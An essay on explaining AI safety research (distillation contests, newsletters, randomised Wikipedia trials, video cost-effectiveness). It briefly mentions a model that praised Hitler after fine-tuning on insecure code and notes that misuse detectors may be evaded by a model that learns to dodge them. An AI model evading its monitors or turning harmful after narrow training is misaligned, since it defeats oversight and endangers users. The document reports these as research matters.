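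- Callum McDougall, who was at Cambridge, founded ARENA, a programme that teaches technical skills for AI safety. McDougall, in *Callum McDougall*, his forum profile, adds that he spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and then moved to DeepMind to do similar work.
- Harrison Gietz ran a research fellowship and helped to direct a Cambridge AI safety group, supporting more than 40 research projects in all. According to Longview's *Harrison Gietz*, he now investigates grants in AI for that philanthropic organisation.

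None of them became a full-time distiller. McDougall's teaching programme is the closest to distillation, and Gietz's work is a different kind of non-research contribution. The contest did much better at its first two aims than at its third.

The contest's counterfactual effect is harder to judge. People who filled in the interest form had most often heard about the contest from a local effective altruism or AI safety group, so many already had a way into the field. Within months McDougall was helping to run a course on distillation, which suggests he was already committed. But the contest took less than a month of one person's working time, plus the prize money, so it was well worth running if it brought in even one capable researcher who wouldn't otherwise have joined.

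### Training people to distil

McDougall's course was the Distillation for Alignment Practicum, which he led with a colleague named Jonas. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week trial starting in September 2022. The organisers wanted 9 to 20 participants, split into three to five groups of three or four, each with a facilitator. They had already rebuilt the course from scratch on Wentworth's advice.

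Participants would spend the first two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful and how to write one. In week three they would practise reviewing literature and breaking down difficult concepts. They would produce a basic version of a post by the end of week four and the full post by the end of week five, then use the last week to decide what they should have done differently. The organisers admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great and hoped participants would help them find out.

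One applicant thought the beginning was too theoretical and wanted to write something short in the first week, get comments and revise it. That is probably a better plan, since a beginner's ideas about good writing aren't much use until a reader has struggled with the result. The organisers don't seem to have published an account of how the trial went.

SERI MATS also included distillation in its programme. This made sense as training, because people who explain a paper soon discover which parts they haven't understood. One LessWrong commenter spent several months writing unoriginal explanations when they entered the field and called it a great way to learn. The commenter also suspected that some later explanatory posts had taught their author more than they would teach readers.

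If the writer benefits most, publishing every exercise creates a problem for readers. A later LessWrong reviewer of *Call For Distillers* found many of the resulting distillations disappointing and argued that all these learning exercises had made good distillations harder to find. The reviewer, who had probably once encouraged people to write them, also pointed out that Wentworth's title asked for distillers, whereas contests and training programmes mostly produced distillations. A student might write one good explanation in a month but is unlikely to develop the skill that Wentworth wanted people to invest in.

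A training programme could avoid this by keeping most exercises private and publishing only those that helped a test reader. But students would then lose public evidence of their work, which they need when they apply for jobs.

### AISafety.info

AISafety.info, founded by the video-maker Rob Miles, works more like an encyclopaedia than a contest. Contributors write answers to particular questions, and the project releases them under a permissive licence that lets others reuse and revise them. At its writing events, each main author had to register the question they chose so that two people wouldn't answer the same one.

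The project has relied heavily on volunteers. When brook, one of them, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which work most needed distilling, another member of the project listed whole categories, including the research agendas of alignment organisations, AI policy proposals, forecasts and the abilities of current models. The team kept a prioritised list of missing content and wanted more help with it. A third person, who was working on a similar project and apparently had not known about the overlap, asked to coordinate.

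The site also ran distillation fellowships. The second began in July 2023 and lasted three months. Fellows have more time than volunteers at a weekend event to learn a subject and respond to an editor, but three months is still short. An answer that several people have revised is also harder to show to an employer than a post with one name on it. Shared authorship is better for readers, though, because someone else can update the answer after its first author leaves.

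### Publications that lasted and publications that stopped

Some regular publications have lasted longer than Distill. They differ in who writes them, who reads them and how much they cover.

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. It was weekly at first, and gave researchers short summaries of new work along with his own opinions. He later joined DeepMind, and regular issues stopped in 2022. A newsletter like this is difficult to hand over because readers subscribe partly for the writer's judgment.

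AXRP also depends on one person, Daniel Filan, who has interviewed researchers on the podcast since 2020 with support from the Long-Term Future Fund and listeners. One LessWrong reader praised the episodes for being short enough to listen to and detailed enough to help people form their own opinions. An interviewer still has to understand the work well enough to ask good questions, but the guest supplies the examples and corrects misunderstandings immediately. An interview also takes much less writing than a distillation and guarantees access to the author.

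The monthly *AI Safety at the Frontier*, by Johannes Gasteiger, is for readers who can already follow a technical paper. An edition from early 2026 covered seven papers. Two of them, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described detectors that use little compute to look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. Gasteiger compared the two designs and noted that neither paper dealt with a model that learns to evade its detector. Without the newsletter, readers would have had to work that out from the two abstracts.

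Seven papers a month is 84 a year, a small fraction of what the field publishes. Being selective makes the work manageable but gives the writer a lot of influence over what readers notice. Five of the seven papers in that edition came at least partly from Anthropic.

Arb Research's yearly review covers far more work in much less depth. As a consultancy, Arb can divide the work among several people and replace those who leave. The AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, is for students and people who run courses. It doesn't need a new issue every month, but somebody has to revise its chapters as the field changes.

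The Center for AI Safety (2026) was still publishing its own newsletter in mid-2026. The newsletter requires no technical background and covers news such as a papal encyclical on AI, so it can reach far more people than a guide to new papers. An organisation with a public message also has its own reason to pay for such a newsletter.

How long a project lasts may depend more on how much work each issue takes than on whether an organisation or an individual runs it. Filan has kept going for years as an individual, while Distill stopped publishing despite having a whole team. Distill's editors spent tens of hours helping authors rebuild articles, whereas an interviewer or newsletter writer can choose a smaller task and publish without perfecting it. These are only a few cases, however, and nobody has counted the newsletters that stopped early.

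### Pay, credit and a career

Wentworth advised new independent distillers to write a few good examples and use them to apply for a grant, suggesting the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund collapsed that November along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed it. One commenter on his post had already argued that an organisation should create a distilling job, because an employee gets mentoring, colleagues and more security than someone who relies on successive grants.

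A few employers offered distillation work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said that some of its new research assistants and fellows would distil as part of their jobs. The researchers behind infra-Bayesianism advertised a post close to Wentworth's idea of an adjunct distiller. Such a post gives the distiller a wage and regular access to the researchers, who can correct mistakes before publication.

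Other people suggested bounties. One proposal was to publish a list of papers and pay for each distillation according to its votes on the Alignment Forum, with higher payments at 10, 25 and 50 points. This would be easy to run, but voters may reward a famous subject or an enjoyable style, and most of them wouldn't check the explanation against the paper. Another was for researchers to contribute to the bounties they cared about and for a funder to add money to those with wide support, which would give distillers a better idea of what people wanted explained. Wentworth declined to offer bounties for his own work because he didn't want to administer them.

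Offering distillers more money would probably help more than offering them more credit. Distill offered peer review, a permanent citation and tens of thousands of readers, but still had only a small pool of potential authors. A funder could pay for the hundred hours of work, but would still have to find someone with the necessary skills.

Even a well-paid distiller may leave if the job offers no career prospects. One applicant to the practicum called distillation a "Plan B" in case research engineering didn't work out. Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up the ideas of two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu was doing this to move into technical research later. He called this a good strategy and expected many people to follow it, but expected long-term specialists to become better distillers.

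## Whether explanation speeds the uptake of results

Paying distillers makes sense only if their explanations change what other researchers do. A result is taken up when people other than its authors cite, replicate, extend or apply it. Randomised trials in chemistry and law suggest that a short explanation changes what professionals write if they can find it easily. There is much less evidence that a good explanation has more effect than a mediocre one, or that either would have the same effect in alignment.

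### How to measure uptake

Measuring the speed of uptake requires knowing when people started using a result, as well as how many did. Suppose 50 people would use a result within five years without a good explanation, and the same 50 would use it within two years with one. That is a gain, but someone who counted users only at the end of the five years would conclude that the explanation had done nothing.

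Each of the obvious measures misses something:

- The time until an outside team first replicates or extends a result is probably closest to what distillers hope to change. It misses failed replications that nobody publishes, and most use inside AI companies.
- Citations are easy to count, but authors also cite papers that didn't influence them, which Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, call "rhetorical" citation. The size of a field matters too. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations and found that new papers in large fields struggle to get read and cited unless they build on work that is already widely cited. A clearly explained new idea might therefore go uncited for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation.
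- Reuse of code shows that somebody got far enough to try running it. But a theorem has no code to download, and a hundred downloads may come from one class doing an exercise.
- Reuse of wording can reveal influence that nobody acknowledges. But people can repeat a phrase without understanding it, or use an idea in their own words.
- The number of newcomers who start work on a topic shows whether it has become easier to enter. It leaves out established researchers, and newcomers may have chosen the topic because it had jobs.

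Important results attract both users and explainers, so by any of these measures, explained results would probably have more users than unexplained ones even if the explanations had no effect. The most reliable way to avoid this problem is to choose at random which results get an explanation.

### Adding chemistry to Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran a trial of this kind. They used textbooks and university syllabuses to list advanced chemistry topics, then checked which ones Wikipedia already covered. It had 93% of the upper-level undergraduate topics but only 47% of the master's-level topics. They paid PhD students $100 an article to write about missing graduate topics, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. The students produced 43 articles, averaging about 240 words. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back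 the rest.

They then measured whether chemists' wording moved towards the uploaded articles. They compared the words in each Wikipedia article with those in papers from 50 leading chemistry journals, giving more weight to rare words. The score, called cosine similarity, is 0% if two texts share no words and 100% if they use the same words in the same proportions. The average was about 11%. The researchers compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from three to nine months after it.

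Scientific language drifts over time, so the withheld articles provided the baseline. Thompson and Hanley calculated the effect by subtracting the change for withheld articles from the change for uploaded ones:

*effect = 0.041 − (−0.077) = 0.118 percentage points*

The literature moved slightly away from the withheld articles and slightly towards the uploaded ones. The researchers estimated from simulations that this shift corresponds to about 1 meaningful word in 830. The standard error was 0.036 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 word in 2,100 to 1 in 530. The effect probably varied a lot between papers, with a few changing noticeably and most not at all.

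The analysis used 887,159 pairs of texts, but the trial randomized only 43 Wikipedia articles, so a few topics that happened to become fashionable could have affected the result. Thompson and Hanley adjusted their standard errors for this, although such adjustments are less reliable with so few articles.

Thompson and Hanley's results also changed a good deal between versions of the paper. In the first version, they put the effect at 1 word in 300. It was concentrated in less prestigious journals and was larger in poorer countries than in richer ones, except for the very poorest. In the later version, they found no significant difference between journals, and the effect was largest in the richest countries. The average similarity score also fell from 22% to 11%, so they had evidently changed how they calculated it. It is some reassurance that they found a significant overall effect in the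 same direction both times, but the findings about who benefited most are much less trustworthy.

Thompson and Hanley found significant effects in papers' introductions, results and conclusions, but not in their methods sections. That would fit chemists using Wikipedia like a review article, to place their work in context when writing it up, rather than to plan experiments. But the estimate for methods was positive and imprecise, and many chemists would have planned their experiments before the upload. The researchers sensibly treat the methods result as inconclusive.

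They also checked whether papers listed as references in the uploaded articles gained citations. These papers received about 21% more citations than papers listed in the withheld articles, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. Other analyses gave mixed results. In the abstract they report "causal evidence" that citations increased, but in the text they call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. In the first version of the paper, Thompson and Hanley had found no support for this effect.

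### Why readership matters

A second wave of the trial, in November 2015, used 45 articles on econometrics, the statistical methods of economics. Each received only about 100 views a month, while the chemistry articles, or the longer pages into which Wikipedia's editors merged some of them, averaged over 4,400. Thompson and Hanley estimated an average effect of 0.070 points for econometrics, with a standard error of 0.052, which is compatible with no effect or with one as large as in chemistry. Too few people saw the econometrics articles for the trial to show whether economists are harder to influence than chemists.

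Readership also matters to the claim that Wikipedia is about 2,000 times as cost-effective as traditional ways of spreading research. Thompson and Hanley multiplied 4.7 words per paper by 85,000 papers, most of them in journals they hadn't examined, to estimate that a $100 article changed some 400,000 words across the literature. They also counted every changed word as equally valuable, though many changes may have made no difference to the chemistry. An article on a specialised alignment result would probably have a readership closer to that of the econometrics pages and far fewer papers to influence.

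The trial also tested whether having an explanation on Wikipedia makes a difference, not whether a good explanation has more effect than a bad one. The articles were short, and the same writers produced both groups. The trial didn't settle the question of speed either. Thompson and Hanley acknowledged that Wikipedia might only speed up the spread of wording that would have spread anyway, and said that telling the difference would probably require data over a longer period.

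### The same design in Irish courts

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design in law. Law school staff and students wrote summaries of 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired each case with one from the same year and area of law that had a similar number of judicial citations and similar media attention. They uploaded 77 of the summaries, chosen at random, between April 2019 and May 2020 and kept the other 77 private.

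Judges cited the cases with Wikipedia articles over 20% more often, according to MIT News. Thompson and colleagues also found traces of the articles' wording in later judgments. The additional citations are stronger evidence of uptake than a change in vocabulary alone, because judges cite precedents to justify their decisions.

The effect appeared only in the High Court, where caseloads are heavier. Thompson and colleagues suggest that judges and their staff may rely more on Wikipedia when they are short of time. That is plausible, but the higher courts also decide fewer cases, so an effect there would be harder to detect. If time pressure is the reason, short explanations might also help alignment researchers, many of whom can't keep up with new papers.

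According to MIT News, the increase in citations was particularly strong for cases that supported the judge's argument. Perhaps some judges had already reached a conclusion and used Wikipedia to find support for it. A researcher could use a distillation the same way, and the extra citation would then look like uptake but wouldn't show that the explanation had changed anyone's mind.

### Better writing and better reception

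Neither Wikipedia trial varied the quality of an explanation. *Writing matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), which people had discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, came closer. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each of 30 economics papers by PhD students in New Zealand, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One editor improved the structure and the other polished the sentences. The students then checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

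Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five different papers in edited form. They didn't know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. The published results, with 95% confidence intervals worked out from the standard errors, were:

| What the economists judged | Change after editing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.39 |
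| Chance of accepting it for a conference | +8.4 percentage points | 3.2 to 13.7 |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 percentage points | 0.2 to 7.9 |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | −5.1 percentage points | −11.7 to 1.5 |

Editing raised quality by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists put their average chance of accepting an original paper at 59%, and editing raised it to about 67%. The fall in rejections without review wasn't statistically significant.

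These figures measure how well a paper is received. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on each paper and then moved a slider to show how likely they would be to accept it. Nobody had to understand a result well enough to use it, and Feld and colleagues didn't check afterwards whether anyone used the results. Good reception can still lead to uptake, though it is only a first step, because people skim many papers before deciding which to read.

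The economists rated identical research more highly because someone had improved the prose. This should worry distillers a little, because if clear writing raises readers' opinion of a result whether or not it is sound, a good explanation of a mistaken argument could spread the mistake.

Editing seemed to help poorly written papers most. Their quality ratings rose by 0.29 standard deviations, while the gain for well-written papers wasn't statistically significant. But the difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance, so this is only a reasonable guess. Only 4 of the 22 students were native English speakers, so the editors may have had more to improve than they would in a typical alignment paper.

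Unlike a distiller, these editors lacked the expertise to change a paper's technical content and were told not to. They couldn't add a missing example or find the step on which a proof depends. The experiment may therefore understate what distillation can do, and it can't show whether a distiller would have introduced errors.

Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. Feld and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which rewriting the conclusions of four management papers more clearly made experts think less of them. In a more recent experiment, undergraduates understood abstracts better after researchers had improved the writing. Other studies only looked for a correlation between good writing and scientific impact. Better-written papers had more, less or about the same impact, depending on the discipline and the measures.

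Two of the three authors worked for the consultancy that did the editing, which received NZ$7,500 for the work. They disclosed this, registered the experiment in advance and released their data, so readers can check the analysis.

### Reviews and social media

An explanation can also take citations away from the work it explains. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) examined what happened when a review cited one of 5.9 million articles. They counted only reviews in the Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to summarise a subject. Their statistical model allowed for each article's natural rise and fall in citations.

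The model predicted that an article with its other characteristics at baseline values would receive about 11% fewer citations a year after its first review. Among the articles that reviewers actually cited, the median predicted loss was nearly 40% for each review. About 30% of these articles gained citations, and roughly one in eight of those were predicted to more than double their citations.

McMahan and McFarland think this happens because later authors cite the review in place of the articles it covers. Reviews also change which articles people treat as central, shifting attention from small specialised clusters to a few articles that connect them. This gives newcomers a simpler picture of the subject, but they may never hear of work the reviewer treated as marginal.

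This evidence is correlational. A reviewer may choose a topic just before interest in it fades, and articles on that topic would then have lost citations even without the review. McMahan and McFarland tried to address this by comparing articles that seemed equally likely to attract a review, but they couldn't assign reviews at random.

Even if reviews do cause the loss, people may still be using the results. A hundred researchers might learn an idea from a review and cite only the review. The Wikipedia trials are less vulnerable to this problem because scientists and judges rarely cite Wikipedia itself. Anyone measuring the effect of an alignment distillation should therefore count citations of both the distillation and the original paper. A researcher who invites distillers to explain a result may have to accept fewer citations to reach more readers.

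Cause is just as hard to separate from selection when people promote machine-learning papers on social media. A well-known researcher will usually recommend papers that already look important, and those would probably get more citations than most even without the recommendation. Comparing them with other papers on the same topic helps, but the researcher has read them and may have noticed strengths that don't appear in the data. Someone with a large following could get better evidence by picking pairs of papers they would be equally happy to recommend and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair to post.

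### Interpretability and infra-Bayesianism

Two areas of alignment that began to attract attention in 2020 show why the link between explanation and uptake is hard to establish from history. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, has since become one of the largest areas of safety research. Infra-Bayesianism still has few users, although several people have tried to explain it.

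Interpretability had good explanations from early on. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues introduced the study of circuits in Distill. Circuits are small groups of connected units inside a network that perform a recognisable task. Anthropic researchers published a mathematical guide to circuits in simple language models in December 2021. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, released the code library now called TransformerLens, which lets people inspect and alter a model's internal activity. That December he published a long glossary and a list of 200 open problems. McDougall's ARENA taught newcomers to use the library.

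Few people outside the small group around Vanessa Kosoy seem to have published work that uses infra-Bayesianism, despite several explanations of the theory. Kosoy and Alexander Appel began their series of posts on it in August 2020. By March 2021, another researcher had written a guide to the posts and Kosoy had discussed the theory on AXRP. Other writers published a more elementary introduction and a set of exercises in 2022.

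The basic idea of infra-Bayesianism is fairly easy to state. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to rain. An infra-Bayesian agent might know only that the probability is between 20% and 60%, and would choose the plan with the best worst-case expected result across that range. But proving anything new with the theory requires graduate-level mathematics, so a reader who understands the rain example is still far from being able to contribute.

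A student can make progress much sooner in interpretability than in infra-Bayesianism. Small language models are free to download, and in an afternoon a beginner with TransformerLens can switch off part of one and see what changes. A failed experiment often suggests another. Infra-Bayesianism has nothing comparable, and a student who gets stuck on a proof may have nobody to ask.

Students who learned interpretability could also hope for a paid job, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both hired teams to work on it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then brought more people and funding into AI safety. The sharpest proportional rise in Silva's count of conference papers, between 2023 and 2024, came soon after Nanda's glossary. One would expect that timing if the glossary had helped, but also if it had made no difference and people had followed the money. The count also covers all safety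 research, so it can't show how much of the rise came from interpretability.

Popularity can also lead to explanations, since it makes more sense to write a glossary for a growing field than for one with few readers. The code library complicates the comparison further because it made experiments easier to run as well as to understand.

The history of infra-Bayesianism suggests that repeated explanation isn't enough when readers can't easily use what they have learned. The explanations may still have had some effect, since the theory might have had even fewer users without them. They also may not have been good enough. Interpretability had so many advantages at once that its growth can't show how much the explanations contributed.

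A comparison within interpretability would be more informative. Someone could list findings from the same year that needed similar models and computing power, record when the first tutorial on each appeared, and check whether people outside the original team extended that finding more often afterwards. Tutorial writers would still have chosen the most promising findings, but the jobs, tools and funding would be similar.

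Rapid growth isn't necessarily good for the field. A clear tutorial may persuade a student to work on an accessible question that fifty other people are already studying instead of a neglected one. Measuring uptake by the number of newcomers would count this as a success.

### A trial within alignment

The trials in chemistry, economics and law can't show how alignment researchers would respond, because their field is much smaller and many of them already talk to one another. A funder could test this directly with a trial that borrows from the Wikipedia design:

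1. The organisers collect recent alignment results whose authors agree to take part. They pair results with similar topics, publication dates and early citations, and match those that come with usable code.
2. They toss a coin for each pair. A distiller explains the winning result, and the organisers post the explanation on a public site.
3. They post the abstract of the other paper on the same site on the same day. Both results then get similar publicity, so a difference in uptake is more likely to come from the explanation.
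4. For at least a year, they record the date of every outside replication, extension and reuse of code. The people who decide what counts shouldn't know which papers had explanations.
5. When the trial ends, distillers can explain the remaining results.

The main outcome could be the share of results that an outside team extends within a year. The trial's size would depend on how large an effect the organisers wanted to detect. The table assumes that outside teams would extend 30% of the results without an explanation, and that each distillation takes 60 hours. A trial of the stated size would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise shown, at the usual 5% significance level.

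| Results in each group | Rise the trial could detect | Hours of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | from 30% to 72% | 1,260 |
| 42 | from 30% to 60% | 2,520 |
| 93 | from 30% to 50% | 5,580 |

A trial with 21 results in each group, about the size of the one in chemistry, would detect only an enormous effect. Detecting a rise to 50% would take nearly three years of one person's full-time work, plus the work of recruiting authors and tracking papers. That is expensive, but a funder who planned to support several distillers for years might reasonably pay to find out whether they help. Recording exact dates would also let the organisers detect whether explanation sped up uptake that would have happened anyway.

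Each result in a third group could get a summary written in six hours. If these results did as well as those with full distillations, funders should pay for more summaries, since ten would take as long to write as one distillation. If only the full distillations had an effect, the extra work would be easier to justify.

The greatest risk is that the two groups of results affect each other. Researchers have limited time, so a team that extends an explained result may drop a plan to extend an unexplained one. This would look like a benefit in the trial even though the total amount of useful work hadn't changed. To check for this, the organisers could have distillers explain most of the results in some topics and only a few in others, again at random. If the unexplained results did worse in topics with many explanations, part of the apparent benefit would be displacement.

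A trial that takes less work could use research fellowships. Every programme would give its fellows the same 20 recent papers to read, along with distillations of a randomly chosen ten. The ten would vary between programmes, so each paper would have a distillation in some programmes but not others. The organisers would check which results fellows used in their projects. Writing the 20 distillations would take 1,200 hours, and the trial could finish within months. It would need many programmes, because fellows in the same office would share the distillations, and it would provide little evidence about how explanations affect experienced researchers.

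## Explaining alignment to the public and to policymakers

It is harder to tell whether explanations for the public and for governments work than whether researchers use a result. Researchers usually leave some record, such as a citation or a copy of the code. A single video about AI can cost more than $150,000, but each viewer only adds one to its view count, and an official who reads a briefing may leave no trace.

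### What changes when the reader isn't a researcher

A distiller writes for someone who wants to use a result in their own work. Voters mostly want to know whether to worry and whom to believe, and officials have to decide whether to act. Take the model that praised Hitler after training on insecure code. Each audience needs to know something different about it:

- An interpretability researcher needs to know how the model compared with one trained on secure code, and which questions the experimenters asked.
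- A voter needs to know that a little extra training had effects nobody intended, and that the model gave alarming answers only some of the time.
- An official drafting rules needs to know that customers can retrain some commercial models too, so a model that passed a safety test before release might fail it afterwards.

| | Distillation for researchers | Explanation for the public | Synthesis for policymakers |
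|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Readers can use the result | People understand the issue well enough to form a view | Officials can weigh their options |
| What the writer can leave out | Background that readers already have | Notation, methods and most numbers | Derivations and most individual experiments |
| What must stay | The conditions under which the result holds | How likely, how serious and how disputed the danger is | How strong the evidence is and where experts disagree |
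| Sign of success | New work that uses the result | Correct answers to questions some weeks later | Decisions that take account of the evidence |

A simplification is acceptable if learning the missing detail wouldn't change what the reader does. A voter doesn't need to know how many examples a model was trained on, but saying that the model always talked about enslaving humans, when it only sometimes did, would give the voter a false idea of the danger.

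Public work also often aims to get people to act. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised for a *Director of Public Engagement* to "inform, inspire, and mobilize the public". In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd say their YouTube channel should inform, entertain and energise. An interpretability researcher would probably distrust a distillation that tried to mobilise its readers. Persuasion can be honest, but a writer who wants a particular reaction has a reason to leave out whatever would weaken it.

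### The people who do this work

Video makers need skills that few researchers have. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, describes how the 80,000 Hours team made two documentaries, each of which took about 9 to 11 weeks and about 450 hours of staff time. Writing the script took three or four weeks and limited the channel's output more than anything else. The team filmed for about three days with a hired crew and edited for about a month, and one round of editing could bring more than 200 comments. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team also makes dozens of versions of the thumbnail, most of them after the video is out. This is a sensible use of time because people have to open a video to learn from it, but it also favors whichever thumbnail gets the most clicks.

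Journalists choose their own stories and can publish a criticism without the researcher's consent. The Tarbell Fellowship trains them to cover AI. Fellows take a ten-week course, attend a week-long summit and then spend nine months in a newsroom, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025). Early-career fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, and those with at least five years' experience $90,000 to $110,000. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists Bloomberg, the Guardian and MIT Technology Review among the 2025 hosts. Some of the programme's donors also fund AI safety work, which might influence what fellows cover, but the host newsroom's editors decide what to print.

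Research communications staff work for the organisation whose research they explain. In *Research Communications Manager, Safety*, OpenAI advertises a post in San Francisco that requires at least seven years' experience and pays $185,000 to $205,000 plus shares. The manager would work with alignment researchers to identify their most important ideas, plan the release of papers, help to produce explainers and videos, and prepare researchers for interviews. OpenAI asks for accessible stories that don't oversimplify, overstate the work's impact or cause unnecessary alarm.

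CAIS advertised a job closer to distillation. Its *Communications Lead (Research Translation)* (2026) would turn technical work into explainers, briefs and answers to common questions, and make sure the claims were accurate. But the post reports to the head of public engagement, a former Meta and Robinhood executive whose task, according to CAIS's June 2026 announcement, is to turn research into narratives that "reach and move" people outside the technical community.

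Other writers synthesise research for governments. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between because a yearly report was too slow. A writer on such a report reads many papers on one question, such as whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and decides how strong a claim the evidence supports, and reviewers then challenge the wording.

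About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, but independent experts control its content. The report describes the risks and possible safeguards without recommending particular policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the evidence, but it leaves officials to work out what to do. The report's writers have to explain what hundreds of results show together, including results that conflict, while a distiller usually explains one result in depth.

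### Is public awareness the bottleneck?

CAIS calls public awareness "the single biggest bottleneck in AI safety" in its advertisement for a *Head of Video*. The claim is about voters and officials rather than researchers. One argument for it is that companies may not slow down or spend more on safety unless governments make them, governments rarely act on matters that voters ignore, and voters can't care about a danger they have never heard of.

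The advertisement gives no evidence for the claim, and CAIS has a clear interest in it because it was hiring people to raise awareness. CAIS also says that public interest in AI safety is growing extremely quickly and that posts about it already reach millions. If so, many people will hear about the risks without another video, so making one has less effect than its view count suggests.

Raising awareness may also be the wrong goal. Someone can know that AI might be dangerous without knowing what a government could do about it. A reader discussing *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on what AI safety could learn from climate campaigns, asked whether public engagement is currently a bottleneck, and if so for which audience. A few dozen legislators who understood a particular bill might matter more to its passage than a million slightly better informed viewers.

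### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Marcus Abramovitch makes grants through Manifund, a funding platform that Austin Chen helps to run. In September 2025 the two tried to compare the value for money of AI safety channels. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, count quality-adjusted viewer minutes:

*views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment of message*

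The first three factors give the minutes that people spent watching, and the other three are weights:

- Audience is how much it matters to reach these viewers, with a person picked at random from the world's population set at 1. Abramovitch expects most channels to score between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity is how well the video conveys an important message. An average Robert Miles video counts as 1.
- Alignment of message runs from −1, for the opposite of what the evaluator wants people to hear, to 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants.

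Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos received 31.6 million viewer minutes, assuming that people watch a third of each video. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought 31.6 minutes before weighting. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 379. The figure would be about 126 with the weight of 4 that he gave the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated films.

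Miles replied that both the minutes and the cost were wrong. His own channel had 46.4 million minutes, and the estimate left out his videos for Computerphile, a computing channel. Including those, his total was 121 to 144 million, depending on whether his earliest work counted. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, a figure he got from an AI research tool. He calculated that the estimate was 12.5 to 14.8 times too low.

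Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up while funding himself. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Minutes and cost | Audience weight 1 | Audience weight 4 | Audience weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million minutes, $1 million | 32 a dollar | 126 | 379 |
| 121–144 million minutes, $1 million | 121–144 | 485–575 | 1,455–1,724 |
| 121–144 million minutes, $300,000 | 404–479 | 1,616–1,916 | 4,849–5,747 |

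The highest figure is about 180 times the lowest. The highest is probably too high, since it includes the Computerphile minutes but not what other people spent filming those videos.

The dispute over Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips was sharper. Abramovitch and Chen had estimated 18 minutes of viewing per dollar, while Trazzi calculated 389 from his own data. He said they had the viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and had put his costs at $24,000, when he had done only four weeks of funded work at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that he counted everyone's unpaid time, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. By that method, he said, Trazzi's 13 weeks of work should cost $26,000. Trazzi accepted that figure for the sake of argument and reported a total of 4.15 million minutes, or about 160 per dollar.

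Abramovitch also pointed out that he had asked Trazzi for viewer minutes and received only views. Trazzi replied that they had contacted him on the day they planned to publish, when he didn't have his laptop. Chen said that waiting for everyone would have delayed the work too much, and that they preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. The errors did come out quickly, but anyone who saw only the first ranking would have been badly misled about two creators.

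Abramovitch and Trazzi disagreed about the weights, and better data wouldn't settle the disagreement. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a total weight of 0.1, while Trazzi thought 1 was fairer, so the 160 minutes could count as 16 or 160. Abramovitch gave Miles a high weight partly because he had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch met most of them at social events in San Francisco, and he conceded that this biased the sample. Trazzi added that people might name Miles simply because he started early. Abramovitch replied that the weights were meant to be personal and that readers should put their own into the spreadsheet.

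A commenter who makes videos suggested using advertising prices as a more objective weight. Advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, which suggests that short clips influence people less. But advertisers value people who buy things, so they place little value on a poor student who might become an alignment researcher.

The formula also gives the hundredth minute someone watches the same weight as the first. Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, against 7 for Miles. Abramovitch accepted that later minutes are worth somewhat less, but thought the difference was small, and asked when anybody had last acted on a video of under a minute. One reader replied that basically nobody acts on a 30-minute video either, and thought a short clip is useful because it leads the platform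 to recommend more videos on the subject.

Several critics objected that watching isn't the goal. One compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Trazzi mentioned a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one per 40 views. A collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments, and called viewer minutes an imperfect proxy for them.

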